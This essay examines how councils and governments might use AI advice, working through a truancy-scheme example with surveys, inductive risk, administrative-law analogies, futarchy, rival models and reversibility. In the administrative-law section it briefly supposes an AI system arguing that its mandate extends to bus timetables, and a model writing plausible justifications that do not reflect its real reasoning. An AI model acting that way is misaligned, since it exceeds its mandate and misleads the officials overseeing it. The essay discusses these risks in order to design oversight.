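People seem to object less to AI advice than to AI decisions. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people in Germany to assess one of three ways of setting the EU's budget: politicians decide, an AI system decides, or politicians decide with the system's help. Respondents thought politicians alone were the most democratic, but they rated the mixed arrangement about as highly as politicians alone on the quality of the process and results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

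A later experiment suggests that this acceptance is fragile. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) gave people descriptions of AI used in taxation, welfare and law enforcement. Telling people about gains in efficiency raised their trust but lowered their sense of control. When the descriptions emphasized that officials might be unable to assess the system, challenge its decisions or take the task back, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. People may therefore approve of a scheme when the council introduces it, then withdraw their approval once they learn that officials might not be able to control it.

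Promises of safeguards may do little to increase public trust in government AI. Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2023), in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, found that telling Belgians about ethical safeguards had little or no effect on their trust. It is sensible not to trust a system more because of a promise nobody has tested.

These surveys measure whether people regard a decision as legitimate, not whether it is. A council could win approval by hiding how much its officers rely on the model, but that would make the decision less legitimate. The surveys are more useful as a warning of how residents will react when they find out.

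### The value judgement inside a factual answer

Even if the officer reads every file, checks the model's sources, and relies on it only for facts, she may still be adopting somebody else's values. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that doing science involves making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want far stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 under the name of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

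In the truancy case, let p be the probability that the home visits are worth their cost. Let H be the harm of adopting them if they aren't, and M the loss from turning them down if they are. Acting on the claim that the visits work is the better bet when

p × M > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + M).

Three people could agree on p and still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough:

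| Person | Harm of a useless scheme (H) | Loss from missing a good one (M) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor whose youth clubs would close to pay for it | £300,000 | £100,000 | 75% |
| Councillor who dreads both mistakes equally | £100,000 | £100,000 | 50% |
| Head teacher who sees children falling behind | £100,000 | £300,000 | 25% |

If the evidence supports a probability of 60%, "there is no good evidence that the visits work" is a fair summary for the first person, and "the visits work" is a fair summary for the other two. A council officer who asks a chatbot whether the visits work may get either answer, depending on how cautious the developer trained it to be. Both answers sound factual, but which one is fair depends on how much youth clubs matter compared with school days.

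The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the classic reply in 1956, arguing that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. This is a good reply, and language models can follow it better than most human advisers do. The council should ask for a probability, such as 60%, instead of a yes or no. These figures can be informative. In Vivalt's test of forecasts of economic trials, most models' ranges contained the true result about as often as they were meant to.

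Douglas answers that scientists make judgements of this kind long before anyone states a probability. In one of her examples, a study of rats exposed to the toxic chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of liver tissue at different times and counted different numbers of tumours. Somebody had to decide whether to count the borderline cases as tumours. Counting them makes it less likely that a dangerous chemical will pass as safe, but more likely that industry will pay for needless regulation.

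The council's trial would have borderline cases too. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 pupils in the visited group leave the city halfway through the year, and nobody in the fined group does. The remaining 960 visited pupils miss 9.8% of days and the fined pupils miss 12%. If the analyst leaves the 40 out, the visits cut absence by 2.2 points, just above the 2 points needed to break even. But perhaps the families left because the visits upset them, and the children are missing 20% of days somewhere else. Then absence in the visited group is

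0.96 × 9.8 + 0.04 × 20 = 10.2%,

the cut is only 1.8 points, and the scheme loses money. The attendance records can't settle which treatment is right. An analyst who worries more about wasting money would include the 40, and one who worries more about abandoning a useful scheme might leave them out.

Since an AI agent can easily rerun an analysis, the council should ask for the result both ways and say beforehand which mistake it fears more. This makes much of the value judgement explicit, though not the part that comes from how the developer trained the model.

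### What administrative law offers

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do and that may drift from the purpose they were given. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on the American law developed to control such agencies. He mainly discusses using AI to govern AI, such as to decide when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, but the lessons apply just as well to a council.

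American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and to delegate explicitly on questions of major importance. An instruction to "improve attendance" would be a poor mandate for an AI system. A better one would let the system offer visits to families whose children have missed more than 10% of days, at up to £200 per pupil, and forbid it to impose fines. Replacing fines with visits across the city would be a major question, so the system should need explicit permission to do it. Caputo also suggests that some matters, such as the use of autonomous AI in the military, might be off limits or need heavy human involvement.

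An agency also shouldn't have the final say over its own powers. For forty years, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended it in 2024. According to Caputo, the Court decided that the practice gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight. The same worry applies to AI, whether or not the ruling was right. If the truancy system produces an argument that its mandate covers bus timetables because buses affect absence, a person should decide whether it does.

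The most attractive lesson is to require reasons, because people can then review decisions they couldn't have made themselves. A judge who can't tell whether a limit on a pollutant is scientifically right can still check whether the agency considered the whole record and explained its choice. Courts call a demanding version of this "hard look" review. The agency must give its true reasons, not plausible ones made up afterwards.

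A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any decision, including one that officials made for other reasons. If the Department of Transportation picks an outcome and Gemini then drafts the explanation, a court will receive the kind of explanation that the rule about true reasons was meant to keep out, and it may look better than an honest one. Caputo thinks that reading a model's internal workings and monitoring its step-by-step reasoning could one day show why it made a decision more reliably than anyone can show this for a human agency. He may be right, but current methods are imperfect, and a council shouldn't treat a well-written explanation as proof that the system followed that reasoning.

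Agencies must also publish their plans and consider public comments on them. Caputo values this partly because the people affected have local knowledge. AI could make the practice much better, since a model can read 10,000 comments overnight and reply to each. But the replies would be of little use if no comment could change the plan. A council could publish a list of the changes it made in response to comments.

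All this takes time, which is a serious drawback because speed is a large part of AI's appeal. Hall warns in *Building Political Superintelligence* that if every decision needs a human signature, the advantages of speed and scale disappear. He proposes working out where oversight is essential and relaxing it elsewhere. Procedure can also expand without being useful. When Hall set a group of AI agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. Caputo suggests requiring human approval for very large changes. For the truancy scheme, councillors could approve the rule for choosing families, a person could decide every appeal, and an officer could check a random sample of the rest, since reading a hundred files carefully would protect families better than signing 5,000.

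### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Administrative law leaves people reviewing a judgement that somebody else has made. The American economist Robin Hanson wants to change who makes it. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", and he calls the system futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would decide which policies were likely to raise it. A council could apply it like this:

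1. Councillors vote on a formula, say £100 for each percentage point cut from a pupil's absence, minus the cost of the scheme, plus something for children who report feeling safe at school.
2. Traders bet on what the formula will show in two years if the council adopts home visits. In a separate market they bet on what it will show if the council keeps the fines.
3. If the first market predicts £150 per pupil and the second £120, the council adopts the visits.
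4. Traders in the second market get their money back, and those in the first win or lose according to the result.

Using a market this way has advantages when AI is involved. Nobody has to decide whether to trust a particular model, because both models and people can trade, and those that are wrong lose money. The rule for how much evidence is enough is also public. The council adopts the option with the higher expected value, and anyone who thinks one mistake is worse than the other can argue for changing the formula.

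The formula is the weak point, and it has the same problem as the goals for Sætra's box. Anything councillors left out, such as whether parents feel humiliated, wouldn't count, and they'd probably discover the omission when the market chose something they hated. They could keep the right to refuse the market's choice, but then its choice would only be advice.

The markets also have the same bias as conditional forecasts, since traders treat the council's choice as a clue to its circumstances. The council could avoid this by making a small share of its choices by lottery and refunding all bets on the others. But it would then sometimes have to adopt a policy that everyone thought was worse. And a market on poverty in 2065 would tie up traders' money for four decades, so few would take part.

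People often object that a rich trader could get a policy adopted by manipulating the market price. Hanson replies that if someone pushes a price away from the truth, better-informed traders will push it back because they can profit by doing so. That is plausible for a national question with many traders. But a market on a city's truancy policy might have only six traders, five of them using the same language model, so a wrong price might go uncorrected.

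### Rival models and public ones

An easier reform is to let opposing parties choose their own advisers. Carl Shulman's earlier proposal was for the left and the right to train models and compare them, but a council could use existing models. Each party group could pick one from a different developer, staff could give every model the same data and question, and the council could publish all the answers. If the models agreed about the effect of the visits, neither group could easily dismiss the figure as the other side's propaganda. If they disagreed, councillors would know where to start asking questions. Using models from several developers would also reduce the influence of any one developer's interests.

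Giving each side its own model does much less to expose mistakes that all the models share. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, the first gets 20 wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the second would disagree with it on 16 of those 20, which would alert the council. If their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average Spiro found among three older models, the second would disagree on only about 4. The two models would then agree on more than nine questions in ten, and the councillors might trust them too much as a result. Each group would benefit from keeping at least one human adviser too.

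Some people would prefer a public model. Switzerland has made a start with Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025 along with its training data. A public model can have the advantages of other open models, and its owner has no shareholders. But public ownership gives control of the system to the officials it is supposed to advise or restrain.

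A year after Albania appointed Diella, its AI minister, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed it was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. According to IntelliNews, prosecutors accuse senior officials there of steering contracts to a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the director and deputy director but had indicted nobody, and the contracts in question did not include Diella's own development. The case doesn't show that anybody tampered with Diella, but it does show why "the AI can't be bribed" is a weak argument. A bribe can go to the person who decides which bids the system sees, or who writes its instructions.

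Independent audit therefore matters more than ownership. Auditors would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the data it received, its answer and a record of what the official then did. They could then rerun the case with the bidders' names swapped to check whether the system treated bidders alike, though no audit can show that the government was right to want a motorway. Auditors would also need to report to someone other than the people who run the system, such as the opposition or a court.

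### Decisions that can be undone

Arrangements that let people change their minds reduce the need to get any of this right in advance. Suppose the model gives the home visits a 60% chance of gaining the council £100,000 a year and a 40% chance of losing it £150,000 a year. If the council commits itself for five years, it can expect

0.6 × £500,000 − 0.4 × £750,000 = £0.

If it can stop after one year, and the first year shows which case it is in, it can expect

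0.6 × £500,000 − 0.4 × £150,000 = £240,000.

The advice is equally uncertain in both cases, so the whole gain comes from being able to stop. That is a good reason to pair AI advice with a staged introduction like the one described earlier. The council could also write an end date into the decision, so that the visits lapse unless councillors vote to renew them. Without an end date, a scheme tends to continue because nobody wants to call the vote to stop it.

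The council should also be able to stop relying on AI, which it won't be able to do if it has dismissed its education staff. It could keep a small team to handle a tenth of the cases without the model, which would preserve the staff's skills and let the council compare cases handled with and without it.

Some choices, such as going to war, can't be tried for a year and then reversed. Closing a hospital is also hard to reverse in practice, because the surgeons will have found other jobs. For choices like these, a council or parliament has to rely more on argument beforehand and has more reason to demand a high probability of success before it acts.

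### What people learn by working it out

An arrangement can pass all these tests and still have a drawback that doesn't show up in the quality of any single decision. Harford argues that forecasts are often valuable for the process of making them as well as for the final number. Someone who has a language model write an essay may get an excellent essay, but misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. Similarly, a good scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think in an organised way about things they can't know.

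Harford cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. He presumes this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. Making forecasts could have the same effect in a council. A councillor who is sure that fines work would have to say how large an effect she expects and how confident she is, and might then find out in June that she was wrong by 3 points. She can't get that experience by relying on an adviser's forecasts, however accurate they are. The effect could be smaller in a council than in a tournament, because people who volunteer for tournaments may be more willing to learn from their errors than the average politician is.

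Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that deliberation creates options as well as choosing between them, and that it produces solutions beyond those that generative AI offers alone. They state this more confidently than the evidence allows, because a model can also suggest sending the school nurse instead of an official. A model can't make the nurse and the parents willing to try it, but they often become willing during the discussion.

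The councillors could do all this and still use the model. Before opening its forecasts for the home visits, they could write down their own, with reasons, along with their provisional votes. They would then argue about the differences, make any changes they wanted, and vote. When the attendance figures came in, they would compare them with both sets of forecasts. The extra work would take an evening. If the model turned out to be better than all of them year after year, they would know on which questions, and they would still be able to notice when it stopped being better.
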